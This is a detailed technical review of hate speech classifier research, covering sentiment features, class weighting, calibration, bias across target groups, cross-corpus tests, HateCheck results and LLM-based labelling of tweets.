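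Brivio and Çöltekin are cautious in their conclusions. The published code was incomplete, the original team did not answer some of their questions, and they had to guess several settings. They also looked at the hate class separately. On the Davidson corpus, the sentiment task raised precision for hate, lowered recall, and slightly raised the median F1. On the SemEval data, its effect was mostly negative.

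#### Problems with the original scores

Weighted F1 is a bad measure for this task, since 94.2% of the tweets are in the merged class. A program that never predicted hate would have an accuracy of 94.2% and a weighted F1 of 91.4%. The network without sentiment had an accuracy of 94.5%, and the full model reached 95.1%.

The full model's two scores are also inconsistent. With 95.1% accuracy on these classes, weighted F1 can reach at most about 95.8%, and only if the model finds every hate tweet. Zhou and colleagues report 96.3%. The two figures may come from different points in training, or one may be a mistake. Either way, the two-point gain in weighted F1 is less reliable than the 0.6-point gain in accuracy.

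A more basic problem is that the labels in the sentiment data may mark racism or sexism rather than sentiment. The data consists of 31,962 tweets from a Kaggle page named after a practice problem on Analytics Vidhya. *Comprehensive Hands on Guide to Twitter Sentiment Analysis with dataset and code* (Joshi, 2018), a tutorial for that site, works through a problem with the same name and number of training tweets, in which the labels mark whether a tweet is racist or sexist. The catalogue page for TensorFlow's *tweets_hate_speech_detection* gives the same description and count.

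Nobody seems to have confirmed that the two files are identical, but the class sizes also suggest that they are. Zhou and colleagues list 2,242 negative tweets and 29,720 positive ones. It would be odd for 93% of ordinary tweets to be positive and none neutral, while 7% is a plausible share for racist and sexist tweets in a collected dataset. If the files match, the "sentiment" task was a second hate speech task, with more examples of hate speech than the Davidson corpus. Neither the original gain nor the loss in the repetition would then be evidence about sentiment.

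#### Other tests of hate against the rest

Benito, Araque and Iglesias (2019), in *GSI-UPM at SemEval-2019 Task 5*, worked on the same competition data with hand-built features. They expected hate speech to have negative polarity, so they tried TextBlob's polarity and subjectivity scores as well as sentiment word lists. In Spanish, sentiment information and short character sequences helped noticeably, and their system came fifth, with an F1 of 0.725 against the winner's 0.730. In English, their features improved results only slightly.

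They don't give a score for sentiment alone. Their English system scored 0.775 on the development set but only 0.42 on the test set, below the organisers' simple baseline of 0.451, so any feature they chose because it helped in development might have been useless on the test tweets.

Some multi-task studies add other information along with sentiment. Awal, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *AngryBERT*, trained a BERT-based model on hate speech, sentiment and target identification. It beat single-task and multi-task competitors on three common hate speech datasets, and they credit the secondary tasks. *Leveraging Multi-domain, Heterogeneous Data using Deep Multitask Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) combines sentiment data with three hate speech datasets. Such combinations may well produce better detectors, but their gains can't be credited to sentiment, because knowing whom a post attacks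 is more directly relevant to hate than knowing whether its tone is negative, and more hate speech examples are useful in themselves.

Brivio and Çöltekin suggest that sentiment might be more useful outside these datasets. Both the Davidson and SemEval tweets came from keyword searches, so many posts in the non-hateful class are offensive or argue against someone else's abuse. An ordinary stream of tweets has far more neutral posts, which a classifier could rule out using sentiment, although the offensive ones would remain.

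### Separating hate from offensive language

Alve and colleagues ran the most direct test. They compared models with and without VADER features, keeping the three Davidson classes and using the same five random splits for every version. They tested two linear models, each with three ways of arranging the decision. With class weighting, adding VADER changed average macro-F1 by between -0.6 and 0.0 points across the six set-ups, and no change in hate F1 was statistically significant. Without class weighting, one model gained 0.4 points of macro-F1 (p = 0.03), but its hate F1 didn't change significantly.

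They then tried features from the NRC emotion lexicon, and a small convolutional network that learned its own representation of the words. The table shows the versions that chose among the three classes at once, all with class weighting.

| Model | Davidson macro-F1 | Davidson hate F1 | HateXplain macro-F1 | HateXplain hate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.5% | 44.2% | 66.2% | 73.7% |
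| with VADER | 74.4% | 44.4% | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| with NRC emotions | 74.4% | 44.1% | 66.3% | 73.9% |
| with both | 74.6% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 75.4% | 44.9% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| with VADER | 75.4% | 45.4% | 66.2% | 75.0% |
| Convolutional network | 72.1% | 41.3% | 63.5% | 71.6% |
| with VADER | 72.3% | 40.9% | 62.2% | 69.0% |

Adding sentiment changes hate F1 by at most 0.6 points on the Davidson corpus. VADER raised the logistic regression's recall for hate from 48.5% to 50.3%, but each test split has only 143 hate tweets, so the gain is between two and three tweets per split. Precision fell from 40.9% to 39.8%. The small effect is unsurprising because VADER scores hate speech and offensive language as almost equally negative.

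The HateXplain results are more favourable to sentiment. Adding VADER and NRC features together raised the logistic regression's macro-F1 and hate F1 by 1.1 points each. A logistic regression that first separated abusive posts from normal ones, and then hate from offence, gained more from VADER, with F1 rising by 2.4 points for hate and 2.6 for offensive posts. These results are the strongest evidence that sentiment may help distinguish hate from offence.

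However, a support vector machine with the same two-step setup gained only 0.2 points for hate and lost 2.4 for offensive posts. The convolutional network did worse with VADER on both measures. Alve and colleagues used only the official HateXplain split and warn against reading much into differences below one point. The larger differences are also hard to trust because they change direction between models. Scoring the HateXplain classes with VADER would show whether hate is more distinctly negative there than in the Davidson corpus.

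#### Which posts change sides?

Alve and colleagues also used HateCheck to test a logistic regression trained on Davidson tweets. HateCheck is a set of 3,728 short invented cases that each test one ability, such as recognising a threat or a quoted insult. Overall accuracy was 45.0% without VADER and 44.9% with it, but accuracy in individual categories changed a good deal, with gains in some offsetting losses in others.

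| Type of case | Correct without VADER | Correct with VADER |
|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with profanity | 36.4% | 45.7% |
| Threats | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| Hate with unusual spelling | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Neutral or positive mentions of a group | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| Replies that oppose hate | 58.6% | 54.5% |
| Abuse of targets that aren't protected groups | 91.7% | 85.4% |

Most of this pattern fits what a polarity score measures. The model got better at flagging hateful sentences with harsh words and at not flagging friendly mentions of a group. It also wrongly flagged more sentences that were negative for another reason, such as an insult to someone outside any protected group. The drop for unusual spellings also makes sense, because a word list has no score for words it doesn't contain. These figures come from a single training split, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

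Sentiment didn't make the models more reliable on unfamiliar data. When Alve and colleagues trained on one corpus and tested on the other, adding VADER changed macro-F1 by between -2.1 and +0.2 points. It did slightly reduce one bias, in that the support vector machine flagged 4.3% of non-hateful tweets containing a reclaimed slur as hate, down from 4.9%.

#### What remains open

Alve and colleagues used only five splits, so they could easily have missed an improvement of less than about a point. They tested scores from word lists, but not networks that learn sentiment or emotion from labelled posts. They ran no pretrained transformers, because their computer was small and had no access to the model weights.

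A transformer might use sentiment differently because it takes context into account. It could learn that "disgusting" matters more next to the name of a religion than next to a food. But it has already learned a lot about positive and negative language from pretraining, so a sentiment score has less to add. The BERT experiments by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues and by Cheng don't show which possibility is right, since both put hate and offensive posts in the same class.

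### A fair test

A builder can run the missing test without writing much code. Alve and colleagues released a script that fine-tunes two transformers, RoBERTa-base and XLM-RoBERTa-base, on their Davidson splits. The script can also add VADER scores to the model's summary of each tweet. A multi-task version would need an extra output layer and a sentiment dataset. The builder should first read a few dozen tweets from that dataset to check that the labels describe sentiment.

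All versions of the classifier need the same training, validation and test tweets, and the same amount of tuning. Class weighting must be on for all of them or off for all of them. In the Alve study, weighting raised hate F1 by eight or nine points in the simple linear models, so a team that switched it on only for the sentiment version would see a large gain unrelated to sentiment.

The multi-task version also needs a control, because training on more tweets can help or hurt regardless of their labels. One option is to train another copy on the same sentiment tweets with the labels shuffled. If the copy with real labels does no better, the sentiment labels haven't helped.

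The main result should be F1 for the hate class, reported with its precision and recall and the share of offensive tweets that the model labels as hate. Macro-F1 should also be reported, but it can rise even if the model improves only on neutral posts. Choosing the best version on the validation tweets, and using the test set only once at the end, avoids the kind of overly optimistic scores seen in the 2019 HASOC results.

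The builder should run each version with several random seeds and compare versions seed by seed, but more seeds can't make up for too few hate tweets. If two versions disagree on 10% of the hate tweets, a single test split with 143 of them gives about 14 disagreements. One version would have to catch seven or eight more hate tweets than the other, a difference of about five points in recall, to rule out luck with reasonable confidence. Dividing the corpus into five parts and testing on each in turn would cover all 1,430 hate tweets. That would give about 143 disagreements, and a lead of 24 tweets, or 1.7 points, would be enough.

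## Training and testing the three-way classifier

Adding sentiment scores barely changed how well classifiers found hate speech in the Davidson corpus. Other training choices matter more. Alve and colleagues varied several of them on the same splits, and class weighting had by far the largest effect.

### Class weighting

A classifier learns by reducing its total error on the training posts. The Davidson corpus has 13 offensive tweets for every hate tweet, so a model can keep its total error low while missing most of the hate tweets. Class weighting multiplies the penalty for each mistake by a number inversely proportional to the size of the post's class, so one missed hate tweet adds as much to the total error as 13 misclassified offensive ones.

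The table compares this with three alternatives, all using logistic regression on the Davidson corpus. Oversampling repeats posts from the small classes, and undersampling discards posts from the large ones. A decision bias adds a fixed amount, chosen on validation tweets, to each class's score after training.

| Remedy | Hate recall | Offensive tweets called hate | Hate F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
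| None | 26.6% | 1.5% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| Class weights | 48.5% | 5.0% | 44.2% | 74.5% |
| Oversampling | 51.7% | 5.8% | 43.7% | 74.0% |
| Undersampling | 70.9% | 14.8% | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Decision bias | 51.7% | 5.5% | 44.4% | 74.8% |

At these rates, the weighted model would find about 310 more hate tweets over the whole corpus than the unweighted one, but would wrongly flag about 670 more offensive ones. That is a good trade if people review the flagged posts. A platform that removes posts automatically might prefer the unweighted model, which is right more often when it flags something.

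Undersampling does worst because it discards most of the training data. The other three remedies work about equally well. Class weights also helped a small convolutional network, raising its recall on hate speech from 20.1% to 53.3%.

Class weights help only when hate speech is rare. In HateXplain, where hate speech makes up almost a third of the data, they lowered the F1 score for hate speech from 75.7% to 73.7%.

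### One decision or two?

A flat classifier chooses among the three classes at once. A two-stage design splits this into two simpler choices, and Alve and colleagues tested two versions. The abusive-first design separates hate and offensive posts from neutral ones, then hate from offensive. The largest-first design separates offensive posts from everything else, then hate from neutral. The largest-first design looks attractive for the Davidson corpus because its first stage removes the offensive tweets, which make up 77% of the data.

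With class weights, logistic regression reached a macro-F1 of 74.5% as a flat classifier, 74.6% with the abusive-first design and 73.5% with the largest-first design. The flat and largest-first versions both had a hate recall of 48.5%, so the largest-first design's lower score came from other errors. Over the five test sets, it labelled 48 neutral tweets as hate, compared with 23 for the flat classifier, and 458 offensive tweets as neutral, compared with 421.

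The second stage causes these errors because its training data contains no offensive tweets. If the first stage passes on "that bus driver is a bloody idiot", the second can only label it hate or neutral. Rude words in its training data come mostly from hate tweets, which probably explains the extra neutral tweets labelled hate. A flat classifier could have labelled a neutral tweet with a mild swear word as offensive instead.

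Grouping hate and neutral posts together seems to be the problem, since they have little in common. The first stage's hard decision, which the second stage cannot undo, seems to matter less. When the team instead multiplied the probabilities from both stages and chose the most likely class, macro-F1 rose only to 73.7%.

The evidence is consistent, but the effect is small. A test that pooled all the predictions gave a p-value of 0.007 for the loss, while a stricter comparison across the five splits gave one of 0.07. The largest-first design also did worse with a support vector machine and on HateXplain, where it lowered hate recall from 73.9% to 69.4%.

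On OLID, a hierarchical classifier that followed the order of the annotators' questions improved the first decision, offensive or not, from 72.8% to 74.2%, but it didn't improve the overall score across OLID's five classes. These results don't suggest that a three-class system needs more than a flat classifier.

### Repairing the probabilities

A moderation team may want to use the model's probabilities, for example to review every post with at least a 30% chance of being hate speech. Class weighting makes these probabilities misleading because the model learns as if the three classes were equally common.

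Suppose that among tweets with a certain wording, 10% are hate speech, 85% are offensive and 5% are neutral. A model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would divide each figure by the class's share of the corpus (5.8%, 77.4% and 16.8%) and rescale the results to total 100%, giving 55% hate speech, 35% offensive and 10% neutral. The study trains a model for each class against the other two, so its figures would differ but be distorted in the same direction.

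Alve and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted predictions into bins by the probability of the chosen class, compared the average probability in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences. An error of 0 means, for example, that predictions made with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

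| Corpus | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| HateXplain | 5.8% | 15.0% | 3.0% |

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw class scores *z<sub>c</sub>* by a single number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

*p<sub>c</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>c</sub>* / *T*) / Σ exp(*z<sub>k</sub>* / *T*)

The builder chooses the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit the validation posts. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident, and a *T* below 1 makes it more confident. The classes stay in the same order of probability, so precision and recall don't change. The best values were 0.87 for the Davidson corpus and 0.52 for HateXplain. Both raise the model's confidence, which fits the example above, where weighting made the model give an offensive tweet far too low a probability of being offensive.

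Temperature scaling may not correct the probabilities for the hate class. In the example, a *T* of 0.87 would raise the probability of hate from 55% to 58%, further from the true 10%. The average error could still fall, because most tweets are offensive and the model rightly becomes more confident about those. The published errors cover all classes together, so a team that needs hate probabilities should check that class separately. Training without weights and using a decision bias is safer. It gives the same F1 and leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

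### Fine-tuned transformers

As one would expect, a pretrained transformer does much better than a linear model at detecting offensive language. Adewumi, Sabry and colleagues (2022), in *T5 for Hate Speech, Augmented Data and Ensemble*, fine-tuned the transformer T5-Base to classify OLID tweets as offensive or not, and it reached a macro-F1 of 81.7% on the official test set. Logistic regression reached 72.8% on the same tweets, or 75.3% with sentiment scores.

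In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) merged the offensive and neutral classes of the Davidson corpus, then fine-tuned BERT on it with class weights. Macro-F1 was 70.8%. They don't give a separate score for hate, but the merged class is so large that its F1 must have been about 96%, which puts the F1 for hate at about 45%. That is no better than the weighted linear models or the list of 178 hate terms.

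On HateXplain, BERT's accuracy of about 69% in the study of disputed posts is only slightly above the 67% that logistic regression achieved.

Unreliable labels could explain why pretraining helps so little. Logistic regression had a hate F1 of 85% on HateXplain posts whose annotators all agreed and 61% on the rest, and only about a quarter of Davidson's hate labels were unanimous. A better model can't learn to predict the outcome of a near-even vote. The BERT result also comes from a test set with only about 143 hate tweets, so the test could have missed a real gain of a few points.

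T5's test score on OLID is a better guide for builders than its validation score. Its macro-F1 was 92.9% on the validation tweets, 11 points higher than on the test tweets. Adewumi and colleagues used the validation tweets to choose which version of the model to keep, which makes scores on those tweets optimistic, although a gap this large probably has other causes too.

### Groups that get less protection

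An average score can hide differences in how well a detector protects each group. Alve and colleagues calculated the weighted logistic regression's recall on HateXplain's hate posts for each target group. The last column also counts a post as caught if the model labeled it offensive.

| Target | Hate posts | Labelled hate | Labelled hate or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 155 | 84.5% | 94.8% |
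| African people | 261 | 83.5% | 92.7% |
| Muslims | 149 | 74.5% | 84.6% |
| Women | 99 | 60.6% | 84.8% |
| Gay people | 90 | 56.7% | 88.9% |
| Refugees | 38 | 55.3% | 76.3% |

The margin of error is about ten percentage points for women and about six for Jewish people, so the gap between the two figures is too wide to be due to chance. The figure for refugees is much less certain.

The model classified most of the missed posts about women and gay people as offensive. Alve and colleagues suggest that it recognises slurs aimed at one group more easily than gendered insults or general language. Gendered insults also appear in many posts that annotators considered merely offensive, which makes them weak evidence of hate. For refugees, the larger problem is that the model classified almost a quarter of the posts as normal, so a moderator who reviewed everything flagged as abusive would still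 not see them.

Class weighting widened some of these gaps. Without it, recall was 67.7% for women and 65.6% for gay people, but barely changed for Jewish people.

#### False alarms on a reclaimed slur

The Davidson-trained model wrongly flagged as hateful 9.0% of tweets with a reclaimed form of the n-word and 3.9% of other non-hateful tweets. This gap slightly exaggerates the effect of the word, because all the tweets with the slur were in the offensive class, while the other group included neutral tweets, which the model rarely flags. The published counts imply a rate of about 4.6% for offensive tweets without the slur, so the word roughly doubles the risk of a false alarm. The support vector machine had a smaller gap, with rates of 4.9% for tweets with the slur and 3.1% for all other non-hateful tweets.

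BERT reproduced the Davidson workers' habits even more closely. Röttger and colleagues gave it 81 invented sentences that use slurs in a friendly or reclaimed way. It correctly accepted 17 of the 19 sentences with the n-word and all 15 with a sexist term, but flagged all 47 with homophobic terms. Testing with a single slur can therefore make a detector look fair when it is unfair to another community.

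### Moving between corpora

Training on one corpus and testing on the other shows how much of what a model learns is specific to one set of labels. The figures are for the flat, weighted logistic regression.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Hate recall | Hate F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Davidson | 74.5% | 48.5% | 44.2% |
| HateXplain | Davidson | 50.7% | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| HateXplain | HateXplain | 66.2% | 73.9% | 73.7% |
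| Davidson | HateXplain | 45.1% | 56.7% | 50.7% |

Across all the designs that Alve and colleagues tried, the loss was between 21 and 31 points of macro-F1.

A model trained on HateXplain flagged about 112 tweets as hate in a Davidson test set that contained 143 hate tweets. That is roughly the right number, even though hate is far more common in HateXplain than in Davidson. But most of the flagged tweets weren't hate. The model labeled 66 offensive tweets as hate and 83 hate tweets as offensive, and changing the threshold can't fix this confusion between the two classes.

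The two corpora seem to put the boundary between hate and offence in different places, as Alve and colleagues conclude. Differences in vocabulary probably contribute too, because the corpora were collected in different years with different search terms, and HateXplain includes posts from Gab. A team that reuses either corpus should therefore label some of its own posts under its own definition and test the classifier on them before trusting a published score.

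### HateCheck

Röttger and colleagues chose which kinds of sentence HateCheck should test by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. HateCheck has 3,728 cases, all in English, grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelt insults. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates that name each of seven groups in turn, so wording can't explain why a classifier does better on one group than another.

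Annotators agreed almost perfectly on HateCheck's labels (kappa of 0.93) because it excludes subjects such as humour, where people disagree about what is hateful. This makes HateCheck easier to score than real posts, but it also removes many of the difficult cases.

The table shows Alve and colleagues' results for logistic regression and the original HateCheck paper's results for BERT and the Perspective classifier. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 50%.

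| Detector | Hateful cases correct | Harmless cases correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on Davidson | 31.1% | 75.5% | 53.3% |
| Logistic regression, trained on HateXplain | 11.9% | 90.0% | 51.0% |
| BERT, trained on Davidson | 75.5% | 36.0% | 55.8% |
| Perspective, December 2020 | 89.5% | 48.2% | 68.9% |

The three models trained on research corpora were barely better than guessing, regardless of their scores on those corpora. Both linear models depended heavily on vocabulary. They did best on slurs, detecting 48.6% and 33.3% of them, and worst on sentences that deny something positive, such as saying that a group's lives don't matter, where they detected 20.7% and 7.1%.

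BERT had the opposite problem and flagged nearly two-thirds of the non-hateful cases, including 72% of the insults to individuals that had nothing to do with a protected group, such as "You make me sick". HateCheck has no offensive class, but these insults also test whether a model can separate offensive language from hate speech. BERT usually failed to do so, even though its training corpus contained 19,190 offensive tweets labelled as not hateful.

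BERT also got only 34.9% of the template cases about women right, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups. The model may have learned the Davidson workers' leniency towards sexist abuse.

#### Current language models

Prompted language models do much better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. Older models did much worse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports average error rates of 94% for Llama-3, 77% for Mistral and 85% for Flan-T5 on sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

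Some old weaknesses remain. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences about different groups, Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations may show why, since a model might describe "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same remark about trans people as an attack on a group. The gap remained even when the prompt included HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic.

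All four models also made the same mistakes far more often than expected by chance. These shared mistakes were mainly on abuse of individuals, which the models tended to label as hateful but HateCheck does not. The boundary between hate and offence therefore still causes errors at 95% accuracy.

High scores on HateCheck need some caution because the cases and their labels have been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Röttger and colleagues also warn that passing a test only shows that a model lacks one particular weakness. HateCheck is in English, which makes it too narrow for a platform that works in several languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but leaves out reclaimed slurs and the harmless meanings of slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

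### How many flagged posts are hate?

None of these tests has a realistic mix of posts. Hate makes up 69% of the HateCheck cases, and even the 5.8% in the Davidson corpus is far more than a platform would see. If *s* is each class's share of the posts and *f* the share of that class that the model flags as hate, then

precision = *s*<sub>hate</sub> *f*<sub>hate</sub> / (*s*<sub>hate</sub> *f*<sub>hate</sub> + *s*<sub>offensive</sub> *f*<sub>offensive</sub> + *s*<sub>neutral</sub> *f*<sub>neutral</sub>).

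The table applies the weighted logistic regression's rates on the Davidson corpus to 100,000 posts, of which 1% are hate speech, 10% are offensive and 89% are neutral.

| Class | Posts | Flagged as hate | Number flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,000 | 48.5% | 485 | 24.7% |
| Offensive | 10,000 | 5.0% | 500 | 25.5% |
| Neutral | 89,000 | 1.1% | 979 | 49.8% |
| All | 100,000 | 2.0% | 1,964 | 100% |

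Only about a quarter of the posts the model flags are hate, down from 41% on the Davidson corpus, and half are neutral. The model also misses 515 hate posts. Even if it never confused offence with hate, precision would rise only to 33%.

The neutral rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. It comes from 23 errors in about 2,080 tweets, so chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 1.6%, and precision anywhere from 30% down to 20%. Davidson's neutral tweets also all contain a term from a hate lexicon, so ordinary posts without such terms should cause fewer false alarms. At a neutral rate of 0.1%, precision would be 45%, and offensive posts would account for most of the mistakes.

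#### What happened on real tweets

HateDay provides results on a random sample to compare with this estimate. Tonneau and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

Much of that drop occurs because hate makes up a far smaller share of the posts in HateDay. A detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision equal to that share, which is about 69% on the English HateCheck and 0.7% on average in HateDay. Compared with that baseline, the detectors did better than random by a wider margin on HateDay. But a moderator has to work with the posts people actually write, and the best detector did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

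The 2026 follow-up is a closer comparison for the worked example. The highest-scoring 3.2% of its tweets included half of the hateful ones, but only 0.29% of the sample was hateful. If 1% had been hateful, as in the example, roughly 14% of those high-scoring tweets would have been hateful, compared with 25% in the example. Most of the follow-up's best results came from Perspective, which performs better than logistic regression on HateCheck, so the example is probably optimistic.

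Offensive posts were a major obstacle, as expected from the lower neutral rate. In HateDay's English sample and several others, they outnumbered hateful posts even among the tweets with the highest hate scores. The follow-up team also prompted a modern language model, GPT-5.1, with a definition of hate speech, but it found a large share of the hate only by flagging many harmless or merely offensive tweets.

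These results are a reason not to remove posts automatically, but a detector can still rank posts for human review. On HateDay, reviewing the top-ranked 1% of tweets would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of tweets, which is about 5.1 million a day in English.

Reviewers can do more with less effort by starting with posts that many people are likely to see. In the follow-up, two-thirds of hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of them attracted 80% of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues ranked tweets by both hate score and early engagement, and estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement with English hate speech would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The estimate includes the cost of three reviewers per tweet, but assumes that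 they decide correctly and act soon after a tweet appears.

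## Using a large language model to assign the labels

A large language model can also label the posts that a classifier learns from, and its appeal is that it costs less than human annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of German TikTok comments, human labels cost about 8 cents each and GPT-5.2 labels about a tenth of a cent. But cheap labels are useful only if the model distinguishes hate from offence sensibly, and small changes to the prompt can change how it does so.

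### Writing the prompt

A labelling prompt normally gives the definitions, the permitted answers and one or two examples, followed by the post. For "that bus driver is a bloody idiot", the model might return "OL, NH", meaning offensive language and no hate speech. Several choices about the prompt have no obviously right answer. The prompter can ask about offence and hate in one prompt, in either order, or in separate prompts. They can also submit posts singly or in batches, and can request a confidence score with each label.

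Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested all 12 combinations of these choices: three ways of arranging the questions, one or six tweets per prompt, and labels with or without confidence. The definitions stayed the same. The team used the 3,000 Davidson tweets that people had relabelled in the experiment on questionnaire layouts, so they could compare the models' labels with human answers to the same questions. Seven models labelled every tweet three times in each design, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers.

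### Stable answers, different totals

Repeated runs of the same model and design had a median kappa of 0.91. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed and was only 0.54 with the human majority label. These figures pool the offensive and hate labels. The table shows each model's average kappas and two results for hate alone. Some of the hate shares are calculated from the between-model differences that Reiter and colleagues report.

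| Model | Kappa, repeated runs | Kappa, different designs | Kappa, human majority | Average hate share | Tweets whose hate label changed between designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 32.1% | 72.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 32.7% | 29.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 33.3% | 37.9% |
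| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 35.6% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 39.8% | 21.8% |

Llama 4 gave the most repeatable answers, yet four of the other six models agreed better with people. High agreement between runs shows only that chance has little effect on the answer. A model that treats every sexist swear word as hate will label "Learn to park, you stupid b****" as hate every time, and its kappa between runs will be perfect whether or not the label fits the definition.

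GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini were both very stable, but GPT-5.4 labelled about 560 of the 3,000 tweets as hate on average, and GPT-4o-mini about 1,190. Even if GPT-4o-mini had flagged every tweet that GPT-5.4 flagged, they would have disagreed on 21.2% of the tweets. Agreement would then be 78.8%, with 56.4% expected by chance, so their kappa on hate could not exceed (0.788 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564), or 0.51.

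Across all 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, compared with 26.8% to 33.5% for human annotators across the five layouts. The human labels also depended on the layout, so they can't be treated as the correct answer. GPT-5.4 agreed with them best, although its average hate share was lower than theirs in every layout. It may have missed hate speech, or it may have applied the definition more strictly to everyday swearing than the annotators did. Someone would have to read the disputed tweets to find out.

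### How the design moved the labels

The table shows how much each choice changed the share of tweets with each label, in percentage points. The last column gives the lowest and highest effects on the share labeled hate among the seven models.

| Change to the prompt | Offensive, average | Hate, average | Hate, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions together, offence first (instead of separately) | +2.7 | +2.3 | −5.5 to +11.7 |
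| Both questions together, hate first (instead of separately) | +1.1 | −0.7 | −8.8 to +3.8 |
| Six tweets per prompt (instead of one) | −5.9 | +1.8 | −4.2 to +11.0 |
| Asking for confidence | +2.3 | −1.0 | −12.3 to +2.7 |

The averages are small because the models moved in different directions. Putting the offence question first raised the hate share by 11.7 points for Mistral Large 3 and lowered it by 5.5 for GPT-4o-mini. A prompter therefore can't correct for a design's effect by subtracting the same amount for every model.

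Experiments with people don't predict the direction of the models' shift either. Human annotators marked fewer tweets as offensive when they saw both questions together, while the models on average marked more. When the hate question came first, people marked more tweets as hate, while the models on average marked fewer.

Batching cut costs by about 76%, but its effect is hard to interpret. In the prompts that Reiter and colleagues published, the batch version has a second sample tweet, labelled as hate, that the single-tweet version lacks, so some of the change may come from that example rather than from batching.

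#### The effect on an estimate of hate

These differences matter most to someone estimating how common hate is. With 3,000 tweets, ordinary sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.86 percentage points. Reiter and colleagues estimate that variation between runs adds 0.38, the choice of design 5.72 and the choice of model 6.93. Independent errors combine as squares:

√(0.86² + 0.38² + 5.72² + 6.93²) ≈ 9.0

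The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 17.7 points either way, compared with 1.7 points for sampling alone. For a researcher who has already chosen a model, the margin is about 11.4 points. Labelling more tweets would reduce only the sampling error.

These margins describe a mixed group of models, including the erratic Llama 3.1 8B, so they are probably too wide for a stable model. Still, the standard deviation between designs was larger for models (5.1 points) than for people (2.7 points), excluding the designs that asked for confidence, which had no human equivalent. The comparison is inexact because the human layouts differed from the model designs.

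### What the confidence scores tracked

One possible solution is to keep only the labels with high confidence. Reiter and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's stated confidence with how often its label matched another one. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Label used for comparison | Offensive | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another design | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Same model, another run | 7.4 | 9.6 |
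| Human majority | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| One human annotator | 21.8 | 16.3 |

A model's confidence tracked the consistency of its own labels better than their agreement with people's labels. If one tweet's hate label changed between designs and another's did not, GPT-5.4 had lower confidence in the changed one about 93% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Given these results, Reiter and colleagues' conclusion that confidence doesn't measure stability across designs seems too harsh. Low confidence from a good model is a reasonable sign that a tweet is borderline.

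A high score is much less informative, because a model that consistently mislabels a reclaimed slur as hate can give a high score every time. The scores also depend on the prompt. Grouping tweets in sixes lowered average confidence in the offensive labels by 6.6 points, and the sample answers in the published prompt all have scores between 80 and 100, which may have biased the models' scores toward that range.

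### Models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol also placed their nine models on the human scale of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to compare their thresholds with those of human raters. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human, and Llama 3.3 70B did so most readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to people, with a severity of −0.18, while GPT-OSS 120B had a severity of −0.76. Where a person with a severity of 0 would be equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose the more hateful one about 54% of the time and GPT-OSS about 68%.

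The difference was clearest on the overall hate question, where every model answered yes more readily than its general threshold predicted. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models mostly answered yes less readily than predicted. For example, 65% of people labelled a profane comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions literally and apply the hate label broadly.

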